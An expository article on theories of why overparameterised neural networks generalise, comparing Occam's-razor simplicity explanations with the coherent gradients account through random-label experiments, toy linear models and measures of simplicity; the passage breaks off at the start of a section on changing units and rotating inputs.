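# Gradient descent, shared features and Occam's razor as explanations of why neural networks generalise

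## The problem of choosing among models that fit the data equally well

A machine learning model generalises when it performs well on new data from the source that produced its training data. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure sets using examples. Networks in practical use often have far more parameters than training examples, so a great many different settings of the parameters fit the examples equally well. Most of these settings predict new data badly, as Vardi (2022) notes in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, but training tends to find one that predicts well.

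Researchers disagree about why neural networks generalise. Many appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the observations. They argue that training selects simple functions, and that simple functions predict well. Others argue that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, learns features fastest when many examples share them.

### Learning to classify images

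The example here is CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs. Each photograph is labelled as one of ten things (an airplane, car, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship or truck) according to what it shows. A classifier is a function that takes an image and returns one of the ten labels. In supervised classification, a learning procedure takes a training set of labelled images, here 50,000 of them, and returns a classifier. The other 10,000 images form the test set, which is not used in training.

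The usual theory assumes that the training and test sets are independent draws from one unknown probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over pairs of images and labels. Every classifier $h$ then has a true risk, $P_{(X,Y)\sim\mathcal{D}}[h(X) \neq Y]$, which is the probability that it mislabels a fresh image, and its test error estimates that probability. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. This strong assumption rules out photographs from a different source. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) compare it to an assumption that nature is uniform, but add that the puzzle about generalisation does not depend on it. A classifier's success on new images needs explaining even when they come from exactly the same source.

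A classifier that stores the 50,000 training images with their labels and answers "frog" to everything else has zero training error, but it is right only about one time in ten on new images. Another classifier might also have zero training error and be right nine times in ten on new images. The two differ in their decision boundaries, the surfaces in the space of possible images where a classifier's answer changes. They give the same answers at the training points but divide the space between those points differently.

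Training works on a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the training set. In the simpler case of two classes, with labels $y_i = \pm 1$ and network output $f(x_i;\theta)$ for parameters $\theta$, a common choice is the logistic loss

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i f(x_i;\theta)}\right).$$

A term in the loss is close to zero when the output has the right sign and is large, and it grows as the output moves in the wrong direction. Gradient descent starts from random parameters $\theta_0$ and repeats the step $\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta \nabla L(\theta_{t-1})$. The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction the loss rises fastest, so each step moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction, with $\eta$ setting the step size. Stochastic gradient descent, the version in general use, estimates the gradient from a few examples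 at a time. Because the loss is an average over examples, so is its gradient, and each step is the average of the steps that the individual examples would produce on their own.

An overparameterised network has more adjustable parameters than training examples and can fit even random labels. Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly, and it is called benign when the model still predicts new data well. All interpolating models have the same training error, so something other than the fit must determine which one training returns. The general term for this is inductive bias, which covers anything in the architecture, initialisation or training that makes some functions more likely to be learned than others. In explicit regularisation, practitioners add a preference on purpose, for instance through weight decay, which penalises large parameters. Implicit regularisation is the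 tendency of a training procedure to favour some equally good fits over others without a penalty term in the loss.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers can record every weight and gradient during training, and that the obstacle to a theory is the complex interaction among architecture, data, task and learning rule.

### Networks that fit random labels

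For a long time, the natural explanation of generalisation was that the network could express only a limited range of functions. Capacity is how flexibly a class of models can fit arbitrary labels. A class with low capacity cannot fit every set of labels, so a good fit is a sign that it has found a real pattern. A network with over a million parameters and 50,000 training images does not obviously have low capacity. However, a defender of the explanation could reply that training reaches only a small part of the functions the architecture can express.

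Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, then replaced every training label with a random one and trained again with the same optimiser settings. They also trained on the true labels with and without explicit regularisers, which were weight decay and, for the first two networks below, random cropping of the training images. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

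| Network | Parameters | True labels, regularisers on: test | True labels, regularisers off: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 89.05 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Alexnet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 81.22 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 53.35 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
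| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.39 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

The networks fitted random labels almost perfectly, and training took only modestly longer than on the true labels. They also fitted pure noise used in place of the images. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all the labels, and test error rose steadily towards the 90 per cent of random guessing as the share of random labels grew.

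On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20 per cent training accuracy on random labels. The regularisers mattered more here, since removing them lowered test accuracy on the true labels from 77.84 to 59.80 per cent, though random guessing would score only 0.1 per cent. Data augmentation alone (training on altered copies of the images) brought test accuracy back up to 72.95 per cent. Because augmentation supplies knowledge about images, for example that a shifted truck is still a truck, its success is weak evidence that penalising complexity is important. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation often helps generalisation but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

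They also proved that a network with one hidden layer and $2n + d$ weights can reproduce any labelling of $n$ distinct examples with $d$ input values each. The construction projects the examples onto a line, so that each becomes a single number, and places a threshold just below each number. Each threshold has a hidden unit whose output is zero below the threshold and rises linearly above it. Going from the smallest number to the largest, one can then choose each unit's weight to fit the next label without changing the labels already fitted. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which the experimenters cropped to 2,352 input values each, 102,352 weights are enough for a network with one numerical output. The small Inception network has about sixteen times as many.

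The results on random labels also count against the defender's reply. If training could reach only a small set of functions, too few to fit arbitrary labels, training error and test error would be close together whatever the labels were. With random labels there is nothing to learn, so test error is about 90 per cent, and training error would have to be nearly as high. In fact it was zero or close to it. As Sterkenburg and colleagues argue, the networks therefore lack a simple class of models even if one counts only the functions that training can reach. The theorems about capacity are still true, but they give a guarantee only for small classes, so the success of a large class remains possible but unexplained.

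With the regularisers off, the two Inception runs had the same architecture, number of parameters and optimiser, and differed only in their labels. Nothing they had in common can by itself explain why test accuracy was 86 per cent in one and 10 per cent in the other. A satisfactory explanation has to include how the inductive bias of the network and its training matches regularities in the data.

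Experiments on model size are also evidence against low capacity as the explanation. Textbooks draw test error as a U, because a model that is too small misses real patterns and one that is too large fits chance patterns in the sample. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the curve to much larger models and found that error falls a second time, which is called double descent. They trained models on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, varying the number of randomly generated image features each model combined. Test error followed the U up to a peak at 10,000 features, the interpolation threshold, where the model could only just fit every example and had no predictive ability. With more features the error fell again and ended below the lowest point of the U. Belkin and colleagues also found the curve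 in random forests, which average many decision trees, and Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces it back at least to work by Opper some three decades earlier. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that it depends on measuring complexity by the number of parameters, that one should not expect it under suitable regularisation, and that it is generally absent from studies of how language models improve with size. It is best read as showing that a larger class of models can predict better than a smaller one, even when both fit the training data exactly.

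### The Occam argument and a rival account

Belkin and colleagues attributed the second descent to a preference for smooth functions. Past the threshold, many combinations of features fit the data exactly, and they chose the one with the smallest norm, a measure of the overall size of the coefficients. A larger model offers more exact fits to choose from, so the smallest available norm tends to fall. In a one-dimensional illustration with ten data points, the norm was about 695 with 40 features and about 159 with 4,000, and the second curve looks smoother. They call choosing the smoothest function that fits "a form of Occam's razor". Wilson gives a more general version, which combines a flexible class of models with a preference for the simpler ones among those that fit.

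Sterkenburg and colleagues find a common pattern in such explanations. It comes to an argument with three premises:

1. Training selects among the fitting models in a systematic way.
2. What it selects is simple.
3. Simple models predict new data better.

The premises need separate evidence. The first can be proved in at least one case, linear regression with at least as many weights as examples, which Zhang and colleagues work through. If stochastic gradient descent starts with all weights at zero, each step adds a multiple of one training input to the weights, so the final weights $w$ are a weighted sum of the training inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such sum fits all the labels, and it has the smallest norm of any solution that fits them. The procedure therefore selects the smallest-norm solution even though nothing in the loss favours it. This result does not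 carry over directly to deep networks, for which Belkin and colleagues describe the small-norm preference as conjectured. In their own experiment with random features, they imposed it.

The second premise is definite only once a measure of simplicity is specified. A simplicity bias is an inductive bias towards functions that are simple by some stated measure, and the literature uses several, including the norm of the weights, the smoothness of the function and the length of its shortest description. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), a recurring theme of recent work is that common architectures and training methods skew the learned functions sharply towards simple ones. Evidence for a bias under one measure may not support a bias under another.

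On the third premise, the philosopher Sterkenburg and colleagues, also philosophers, know of no theorem that connects an individual model's simplicity to generalisation in the way that theorems connect low capacity to it. Zhang and colleagues computed the smallest-norm exact fit for handwritten digits, which had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2 per cent. After they passed the images through a standard filter, the norm rose to 390 and the error halved. The comparison shows that a smaller norm does not in general indicate a better predictor, but it does not refute the premise for any one description of the images, because the two norms belong to different descriptions.

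The rival account explains generalisation by the features that examples share, without appealing to simplicity. Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, starts from the fact that each step of gradient descent combines the changes that would reduce the error on individual examples. When similar examples require similar changes, these reinforce each other, so training favours changes that benefit many examples at once. If a network learns to respond to wheels because they appear in thousands of training images of cars and trucks, this will probably help with new images too. With random labels, few features help with many images at once, so the network has to rely on idiosyncratic features, which help to fit only one or a few images. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, present this as a single explanation of both generalisation and memorisation.

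The experiment with random labels is consistent with both accounts. A defender of Occam's razor can say that a simple function fits the true labels but not the random ones, and Chatterjee can say that images that share a true label have something in common, while images that share a random label have very little. Whether the two accounts describe the same thing is an open question. If functions built on widely shared features are always the simple ones, by some measure stated in advance, then Chatterjee's account explains why the first two premises are true. But a feature that thousands of images share may be complicated, as the shape of a horse is, and a very simple feature, such as the colour of one pixel, may be useful for only a handful of them.

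## How gradient descent favours features that many examples share

Gradient descent averages the gradient over the training examples, so every example that shares a feature contributes to learning it, while only one example contributes to learning a feature that no other example has.

### Two toy datasets

Chatterjee and Zielinski, in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, fit a linear model with six inputs, $f(x) = w \cdot x$, to four training examples and test it on a fifth. The loss on an example is $\frac{1}{2}(y - w \cdot x)^2$, and the weights start at zero. In the first dataset, each training example has an idiosyncratic feature, which is an input that is non-zero only for that example. The sixth input is a common feature, which is non-zero for every example and always has the same sign as the label.

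The gradient of the loss on example $i$ is $-(y_i - w \cdot x_i)\,x_i$. At the start of training, the step that lowers the loss on one example is therefore proportional to $y_i x_i$:

| Training example | Inputs | Label | Step that lowers its loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) |
| 2 | (0, −1, 0, 0, 0, −1) | −1 | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1) |
| 3 | (0, 0, −1, 0, 0, −1) | −1 | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1) |
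| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1) | 1 | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1) |
| Average | | | (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼, 0, 1) |

All four examples push the sixth weight, the common one, up. Only one example pushes each of the first four, idiosyncratic weights, so the common weight grows four times as fast. By symmetry, the four examples are always equally far from their labels, so this ratio stays the same throughout training. If each idiosyncratic weight ends at $a$, the common weight ends at $4a$, and the output on every training example has size $a + 4a = 5a$. A perfect fit requires $5a = 1$, which gives 0.2 for each idiosyncratic weight and 0.8 for the common one.

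The test example has inputs (0, 0, 0, 0, −1, −1) and label −1. Its idiosyncratic feature never appears in training, so the fifth weight is still zero. The common feature alone gives an output of −0.8, which has the correct sign and 80% of the correct magnitude.

The second dataset is the same except that the sixth input is always zero, so the training examples have nothing in common. Gradient descent fits each example separately, each of the first four weights ends at 1, and the output on the test example is 0. Training is also slower. With a step size of 0.1, the training error falls below one per cent of its starting value after 35 steps on the first dataset and 182 on the second.

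The weights that gradient descent finds on the second dataset would also fit the first perfectly, so the loss function does not rule them out. Gradient descent finds different weights on the first dataset because the common weight, as it grows, reduces the error on all the examples at once and leaves less of it for the idiosyncratic weights to correct.

The example generalises easily. Suppose there are $m$ training examples, each with an idiosyncratic feature of size 1 and a common feature of size $s$. The common weight now grows $ms$ times as fast as each idiosyncratic weight. If the idiosyncratic weights end at $a$, a perfect fit requires $a + ms^2a = 1$, and the output on a new example has size

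$$\frac{ms^2}{1 + ms^2}.$$

With four examples, this is 0.8 when $s = 1$, as before, but only 0.04 when the common feature is weak, with $s = 0.1$, and the model has then mostly memorised the examples. With a thousand examples, the same weak feature gives 0.91. The common feature accounts for half of the output when $ms^2 = 1$, so a feature half as strong needs four times as many examples to reach that point. If only $k$ of the examples have the feature and the rest have nothing in common with them, $k$ replaces $m$.

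A shared dominant feature is a property of the input that predicts the label across many training examples, is strong enough to dominate the average gradient, and also predicts the label in the test data. The formula covers only the first two conditions, and the third is an assumption about the data, because gradient descent would give the feature the same weight even if it were missing or reversed in new examples.

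### Which solution training reaches, and in what order

For linear regression, one can describe the end point of training exactly. Let the rows of a matrix $X$ be the training inputs and let $y$ be the list of labels. As Zhang and colleagues showed, weights that start at zero end as a weighted sum of the training inputs, $w = X^\top a$, and with linearly independent inputs only one such sum fits all the labels. *On the Generalization Power of Overfitted Two-Layer Neural Tangent Kernel Models* (2021) derives it in two lines: a perfect fit means $XX^\top a = y$, and therefore

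$$w = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y.$$

Any other exact fit is $w + v$ for some $v$ with $Xv = 0$. Such a $v$ is at right angles to every training input and hence to $w$, so $\|w + v\|^2 = \|w\|^2 + \|v\|^2$. The fit that gradient descent reaches from zero therefore has the smallest norm.

In the first toy dataset, any exact fit that treats the training examples alike puts weight $c$ on the common feature and $1 - c$ on each idiosyncratic one. Its squared norm is $4(1-c)^2 + c^2$, which is 4 for pure memorisation ($c = 0$), 1 for reliance on the common feature alone ($c = 1$), and smallest at $c = 0.8$, where it is 0.8. The smallest-norm solution predicts the test example well, but the fit with $c = 1$ predicts it perfectly.

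The result depends on where training starts. Gradient descent reaches the exact fit closest to its starting weights, as *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (2018) shows. If the fifth weight in the toy model starts at −3, it stays there because no training example changes it, and the output on the test example becomes 2.2, which has the wrong sign. With the right starting weights, training can end at any exact fit, according to *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024). The preference for the common feature therefore comes from gradient descent together with a start at or near zero.

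Gradient descent learns first in the directions along which the training inputs are largest. The eigenvectors of $X^\top X / m$ are directions in the space of inputs, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ of each measures how large the training inputs are along it. After $t$ steps, the share of the weight in that direction still to be learned is $(1 - \eta\lambda)^t$, which follows from the closed form for gradient descent in *Minimum weight norm models do not always generalize well for over-parameterized problems* (2018). In the toy model with $m$ examples, the direction that all the examples share has eigenvalue $s^2 + 1/m$, and the directions that tell them apart have eigenvalue $1/m$.

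A large eigenvalue helps only if the labels align with its direction. As a toy version of training on random labels, suppose we reverse the labels of the first two training examples in the first toy dataset. Two examples now push the common weight up and two push it down, so it stays at zero. The model has to fit the labels through the slow directions, and its output on the test example is 0, even though the inputs share as much as before.

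### Adding layers

A deep linear network has several layers of weights but no non-linear units, so it can compute only linear functions. However, the weights of different layers multiply each other, and this changes how they learn. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the case of one hidden layer. They split the correlation between inputs and outputs into modes, each of which pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs. The strength $\sigma$ of a mode is large when the two patterns go together strongly across the training set. If $u$ is how much of the mode the network has learned, then

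$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = 2u(\sigma - u),$$

where $\tau$ is the inverse of the step size. Learning is slow while $u$ is small, then speeds up, and levels off at $\sigma$. The time it takes is roughly proportional to $1/\sigma$. For example, if $u$ starts at 0.001, a mode of strength 4 is half learned at time $1.04\tau$, when a mode of strength 1 has reached less than one per cent of its final value.

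This solution assumes whitened inputs, which are rescaled to be uncorrelated and to vary equally in every direction. With such inputs, all the modes would approach their final values at the same relative rate if there were no hidden layer, so the ordering comes from depth. The solution also assumes specially arranged starting weights, though simulations from small random weights came close to it. A network with non-linear units behaved similarly on one task, but Saxe and colleagues warn that this is "likely to be problem dependent".

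Adding depth makes the model rely much more on the common feature in the first toy dataset. Chatterjee and Zielinski replaced each weight with a product of two weights and started them all at 0.01. Each factor grows in proportion to the other, so the common feature's lead compounds. For small steps, a calculation gives final products of about 0.999 for the common feature and 0.001 for each idiosyncratic one, compared with 0.8 and 0.2 in the single-layer model. The prediction on the test example is almost perfect. The explanation in terms of shared gradients still applies to this model, although the products no longer form the smallest-norm solution.

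Hacohen and Weinshall (2021), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, found a different order of learning. They proved that when the hidden layers are wide enough, a deep linear network learns almost exactly as the single-layer model does. It converges fastest along the leading principal components, the directions in which the inputs vary most, whatever the labels are. This is consistent with the result of Saxe and colleagues, because their whitened inputs vary equally in every direction and so have no leading components. But it shows that a network can learn a feature early even if the feature isn't useful. For example, overall brightness might vary more than anything else in a set of photographs but be unrelated to what they show.

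Hacohen and Weinshall suggest that in natural images the leading principal components often correlate with the class, which would explain why the loss falls faster with true labels than with random ones. They also found that linear networks and standard convolutional networks (image networks that apply the same small filters across the whole picture) learn individual images in much the same order. But different networks still agreed on an order after whitening, so principal components cannot be the only cause. They conjecture that the components govern the beginning of training and that other factors gradually become more important.

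In all these models the useful features are already present in the inputs, whereas a network that classifies photographs has to construct its own. Shi, Wei and Liang (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning*, analysed how networks with one hidden layer of non-linear units do this. Early in training, the gradient for a hidden unit is roughly an average of the inputs that activate it, each multiplied by its label. If the inputs form clusters, these averages point towards the cluster centres, so the unit learns to detect what a whole cluster shares. They proved that the trained network does nearly as well as the best network built from such features. Their training procedure draws fresh examples at every step, so the proof does not cover a network that is trained on the same examples repeatedly and could memorise them.

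Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, calculated what a single gradient step does to every layer of a very wide network. Let $K$ be the table of similarities between the $n$ training inputs. At the start, every layer represents the examples with these same similarities. After one step, the table for layer $\ell$ is

$$K + \frac{\eta^2 d_\ell}{n^2}\, K y y^\top K,$$

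where $d_\ell$ is 1, 5 and 14 for the first three layers. The added term makes examples with the same label more alike, and it is large when inputs that resemble each other also have the same label. By this formula it is 25 times as large in the first toy dataset as in the second.

They then asked when the new features improve prediction, using inputs that consist of random noise plus one strong direction. If that direction was strong enough and aligned with the target, the new features could beat the original ones, however well the original ones were tuned. If the inputs had no such direction, or the target was unrelated to it, the advantage disappeared. This agrees with the toy model, but the benefit is narrow. The step multiplies all predictions by the same positive factor, which undoes some of the shrinkage caused by a penalty on large weights. Without a penalty the step has no effect,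 and it would never change which of two classes a classifier chooses.

### Measuring coherence in image classifiers

To test the explanation on networks in practical use, one needs a measure of coherence, the degree to which the gradients of different training examples point the same way. Chatterjee and Zielinski define

$$\alpha = \frac{\left\|\mathbb{E}[g_z]\right\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|g_z\|^2\right]},$$

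where $g_z$ is the gradient for example $z$ and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples. The numerator is proportional to how much a small step along the average gradient lowers the loss. The denominator is how much the loss would fall if each example could have a step of its own. They report $m\alpha$ for a sample of $m$ examples, and interpret it as the number of examples, itself included, that an average example helps. It is 1 if all the gradients are at right angles and $m$ if they are identical. At the start of training it is 2.5 in the first toy dataset and 1 in the second.

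They trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, on ImageNet and on a copy in which random noise replaced the pixels of every image. They used no explicit regularisation, and the network fitted both training sets. On a sample of 50,000 real images, $m\alpha$ began near 1, rose to about 40 within the first few passes through the data, stayed around 20 while the loss was falling, and returned to about 1. On the noise images, it usually stayed below 5.

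A value of 40 is far below the maximum of 50,000, but gradients can be nearly at right angles and still have enough in common for the shared part to dominate when many of them are added together. In the toy model with a thousand examples and $s = 0.1$, $m\alpha$ starts at only 10.9 out of a possible 1,000, yet the output on a new example reaches 0.91.

AlexNet, an older and shallower network, fit the pattern less well. Its coherence on noise images also reached 40, though this was less than half the peak for real images and came later in training. Coherence on noise was about 1 in the first layer and much higher in the last layers. Chatterjee and Zielinski conclude that the first layer memorised the examples, which allowed the later layers to treat them all alike, and they reproduced this effect in a toy network. Their explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the result.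 If it is right, high coherence for a whole network does not rule out memorisation.

A further experiment compared 500,000 training images that ResNet-50 reliably learned early with 500,000 that it learned late. The early images had higher coherence and a smaller generalisation gap. But when the network was trained on one image at a time, the number of steps it took did not differ statistically significantly between early and late images. An image therefore seems to be learned quickly because of what it shares with the others, rather than because of anything about the image alone.

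### Removing the weak directions

These measurements show that coherence and generalisation are correlated. To test whether one causes the other, Chatterjee and Zielinski changed gradient descent so that directions supported by few examples had less influence. For each weight, one method sorts the gradients of the 100 examples in a batch and clips the most extreme values before averaging. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, stronger clipping reduced overfitting and slowed the learning of random labels more than that of true ones.

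Clipping needs a separate gradient for every example, which is impractical for ImageNet. The ImageNet experiments instead divided the images into groups of 256 and, for each weight, used the median of three groups' average gradients rather than the mean. A direction that matters to only one group then has no effect. On the first toy dataset, with one example per group, this method removes the idiosyncratic features entirely, and the model relies only on the common feature.

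They also tried this with half of the training images replaced by noise. With the ordinary mean, ResNet-50 reached 100 per cent training accuracy, and the gap between training and test accuracy was 77.13 percentage points. With the median, it learned the real images but not the noise, and the gap was 25.90 points. When all the images were noise, the network memorised them with the mean but learned nothing with the median.

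The gap between training and test accuracy can shrink simply because training accuracy falls. In the half-noise experiment, subtracting the gap from the training accuracy gives a test accuracy of about 23 per cent with the mean and at most about 24 per cent with the median. The median prevented memorisation without making the network much better at new images, which implies that nearly everything the network could do on new images came from the strong directions. On the unaltered ImageNet data, the gap fell only from 47.15 to 43.34 points, while training accuracy remained close to 100 per cent. *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (2025) describes the development of optimisers that suppress weak directions as the first large-scale confirmation of the coherent gradients hypothesis. The results strongly support the claim that the network memorises noise through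 weak directions, but they are weaker support for the hypothesis as an explanation of the generalisation gap on real images, most of which remained.

### From coherence to generalisation

Chatterjee and Zielinski use algorithmic stability to explain why a step that helps many training examples should also help new ones. A training procedure is stable if replacing one training example hardly changes the resulting model. Theorems show that stable procedures generalise, because if the model would have been much the same without a given example, its performance on that example is a fair guide to its performance on unseen examples.

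In the first toy dataset, leaving out one of the four training examples reduces the size of the model's output on that example from 1 to 0.75, because the other three still support the common feature. In the second, the output falls from 1 to 0. For longer training runs, the argument proceeds step by step. The starting weights do not depend on the data, and an update along a widely supported direction hardly depends on any single example, so the model stays stable as long as such updates dominate. Updates along weakly supported directions make it less stable.

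Chatterjee and Zielinski turned this into a theorem. For $T$ steps of size $\eta_t$ on $m$ examples, the expected generalisation gap is at most

$$\frac{L^2}{m} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t \left[\prod_{k=t+1}^{T}(1 + \eta_k\beta)\right] \sqrt{2(1 - \alpha_{t-1})},$$

where $\alpha_{t-1}$ is the coherence just before step $t$, and $L$ and $\beta$ limit how quickly the loss and its gradient can change as the weights move. The bound is lower with more examples, fewer steps and higher coherence. The product in brackets is largest for the first steps, so coherence matters most early on.

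They describe the bound as extremely loose and useful only qualitatively. The peak coherence of ResNet-50 on real images corresponds to $\alpha = 0.0008$, which lowers the square root by only 0.04 per cent compared with no coherence. The theorem therefore gives almost the same guarantee for real images as for noise, even though the difference in generalisation between them is what needs explaining. At realistic values of coherence, the argument from stability is informal, though the toy models illustrate it and the experiments support it.

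### Hard examples later in training

The informal argument assumes that the average gradient reflects what most examples have in common. Carbonnelle (2022), in *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior*, objects that this holds only at the very beginning of training, while the network still gets most examples wrong. Once the network classifies an example correctly and with confidence, that example's gradient nearly vanishes. Under the logistic loss, the gradient is proportional to $1/(1 + e^{yf})$, where $yf$ is the output multiplied by the label. If 99 per cent of the examples have $yf = 5$ and the rest have $yf = -1$, the one per cent contribute slightly more to the sum of these factors than the 99 per cent.

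Carbonnelle observed this in an artificial dataset of 30 clusters divided between two classes, with enough noise that some examples resembled the opposite class more than their own. In a network with one hidden layer, the loss on these hard examples rose during the first few steps, which suggests that their gradients opposed those of the majority. By about the sixth step, the hard examples accounted for as much of the total loss as all the easy examples combined.

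Proponents of coherent gradients do not dispute this. Chatterjee had already found that when a quarter or half of the training labels were shuffled, the mislabelled examples made up most of the gradient once the network had fitted the others. Chatterjee and Zielinski use the same fact to explain why stopping training early often helps: late in training only a few examples dominate the gradient, and what the network learns from them is less stable.

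The disagreement is over what the late phase does. In a linear model with a strong common feature, it only adds corrections for individual examples to the shared part already learned. But Carbonnelle found that in networks with hidden units, from about the sixth step, individual units responded more and more strongly to some clusters of a class and less and less to others, so that different units specialised in different clusters. The network reached 96.1 per cent test accuracy, while three variants without this specialisation reached only 80 to 84 per cent. One variant had no non-linear units, one had a single hidden unit, and one used less noisy data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of specialisation. It does suggest that the late phase can improve the features a network has learned, and so involves more than memorisation.

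Some theory also covers the end of training. In *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, Shang, Wakayama and colleagues (2026) study networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent with random noise added to every step. The target depends on only a few hidden directions in the inputs. They prove that if the noise is small enough, the weights of the hidden units eventually gather around those directions, even though the training objective includes a term that penalises such concentration. Under these conditions, the features that matter for the whole dataset are still dominant when training ends. The proof requires Gaussian inputs, and it is not known whether the same is true of networks trained on photographs.

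## Whether a preference for shared features is a preference for simplicity

When gradient descent starts from small weights, it favours strong features that many examples share. Whether this is a preference for simple functions depends on the measure of simplicity, and the usual measures give conflicting results even for a model with six weights.

### How to measure the simplicity of one function

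Perhaps the most natural measure of simplicity is the number of features a function uses, which for a linear model is the number of non-zero weights. This number depends on what counts as a feature. A function that responds only to the average brightness of a photograph uses one feature if average brightness is an input, but thousands if the inputs are pixels. Counting parameters instead can be misleading. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the curves $\sin(\alpha x)$, which have a single parameter, yet $\alpha$ can be chosen to match any labels on any number of suitably placed points.

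The norm of the weights depends on the units of the inputs. If a length is recorded in metres instead of decimetres, its value is a tenth as large, so its weight must be ten times as large to compute the same function. In a deep network, the norm also depends on how scale is distributed across the layers. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through. Doubling the weights going into such a unit and halving the weights coming out doesn't change any prediction. For this reason, *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* rejects a small norm as a fundamental explanation of generalisation.

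Smoothness avoids this second problem because it is a property of the function itself. Dherin, Munn and Barrett (2021), in *The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning*, measure it by the Dirichlet energy, which is half the squared slope of the function with respect to its inputs, averaged over the training examples. They trained a network with three layers of 300 units on ten points in the plane, and it learned a curve almost as short as the shortest path through the points. They also argue that larger gradient steps should produce flatter functions, and the Dirichlet energy of an 18-layer image network trained on CIFAR-10 did fall as the learning rate rose. This shows that training affects smoothness, but not that smoothness makes the network predict well. Smoothness still depends on the units of the inputs, and for a linear model it is the same measure as the squared norm, since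 the slope is the list of weights.

Description length is the number of bits in the shortest description of a function. If the description is a computer program, this is the Kolmogorov complexity, which nobody can compute, so experiments use compression measures instead. The length also depends on the description language. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, one can always switch from an encoding that makes a hypothesis short to one that makes it long, so the choice of language is part of the inductive bias.

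A solution is flat if small changes to the weights hardly raise the training loss. The usual measure is the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss along every weight and is small for a flat solution. The weights of a flat solution can be written with few digits at little loss of accuracy, so their description is short. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) traces this link with simplicity to work by Hinton, Hochreiter and others in the 1990s. But flatness, like the norm, depends on how the weights are scaled across layers. If the output is $uvx$, then $u = v = 1$ and $u = 10$, $v = 0.1$ give the same function, but the trace is about fifty times as large for the second. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) also argues that some functions have only sharp minima, so a sharp solution may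 be the right one.

### Three exact fits to one dataset

Gradient descent fits the first toy dataset with a weight of 0.2 on each of the four idiosyncratic inputs and 0.8 on the common one. A function that uses only the common input also fits the data exactly, as does one that memorises each example through its idiosyncratic input.

| | Gradient descent | Common feature only | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
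| Non-zero weights | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Sum of squared weights | 0.8 | 1 | 4 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 1.6 | 1 | 4 |
| Dirichlet energy | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Trace of the Hessian | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Output on the test example (label −1) | −0.8 | −1 | 0 |

Gradient descent ends at the most complicated of the three functions if complexity is measured by the number of features, and memorisation is simpler. It ends at the simplest if complexity is measured by the squared norm. The common-feature solution is the simplest under another common norm, the sum of the absolute weights. An explanation that appeals to small norms must therefore specify which norm.

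The median version of gradient descent reaches the common-feature solution, which predicts better even though its squared norm is larger. Chatterjee and Zielinski take this as evidence that the norm is not what matters for generalisation.

In a linear model with squared loss, the Hessian depends only on the inputs, so all three solutions are equally flat. Flatness can vary if the model has more than one layer. Suppose each weight is a product of two factors of equal size, which is the flattest way to split it. The trace of the Hessian is still the same for all three solutions, at 2. But the largest eigenvalue, which measures curvature in the steepest direction, is 0.5 for memorisation, 1.7 for the weights that gradient descent found in the single-layer model, and 2 for the common feature alone. By this measure, memorisation is the flattest solution and the common feature alone, which predicts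 best, is the sharpest. It is sharp because a change to the common weight alters the output on all four examples at once, which is also why a shared feature is quick to learn.

*Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025) describes a related conflict in models that multiply several matrices. When flatness is measured by a scaled version of the Hessian's trace, the flattest solutions divide the weights evenly between the layers, but they need not when it is measured by the Hessian's largest eigenvalue.

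### Changing the units and rotating the inputs

A measure of simplicity might agree with gradient descent on one dataset by coincidence. Two changes to the inputs help to distinguish between the candidate measures, because they affect some but not others.

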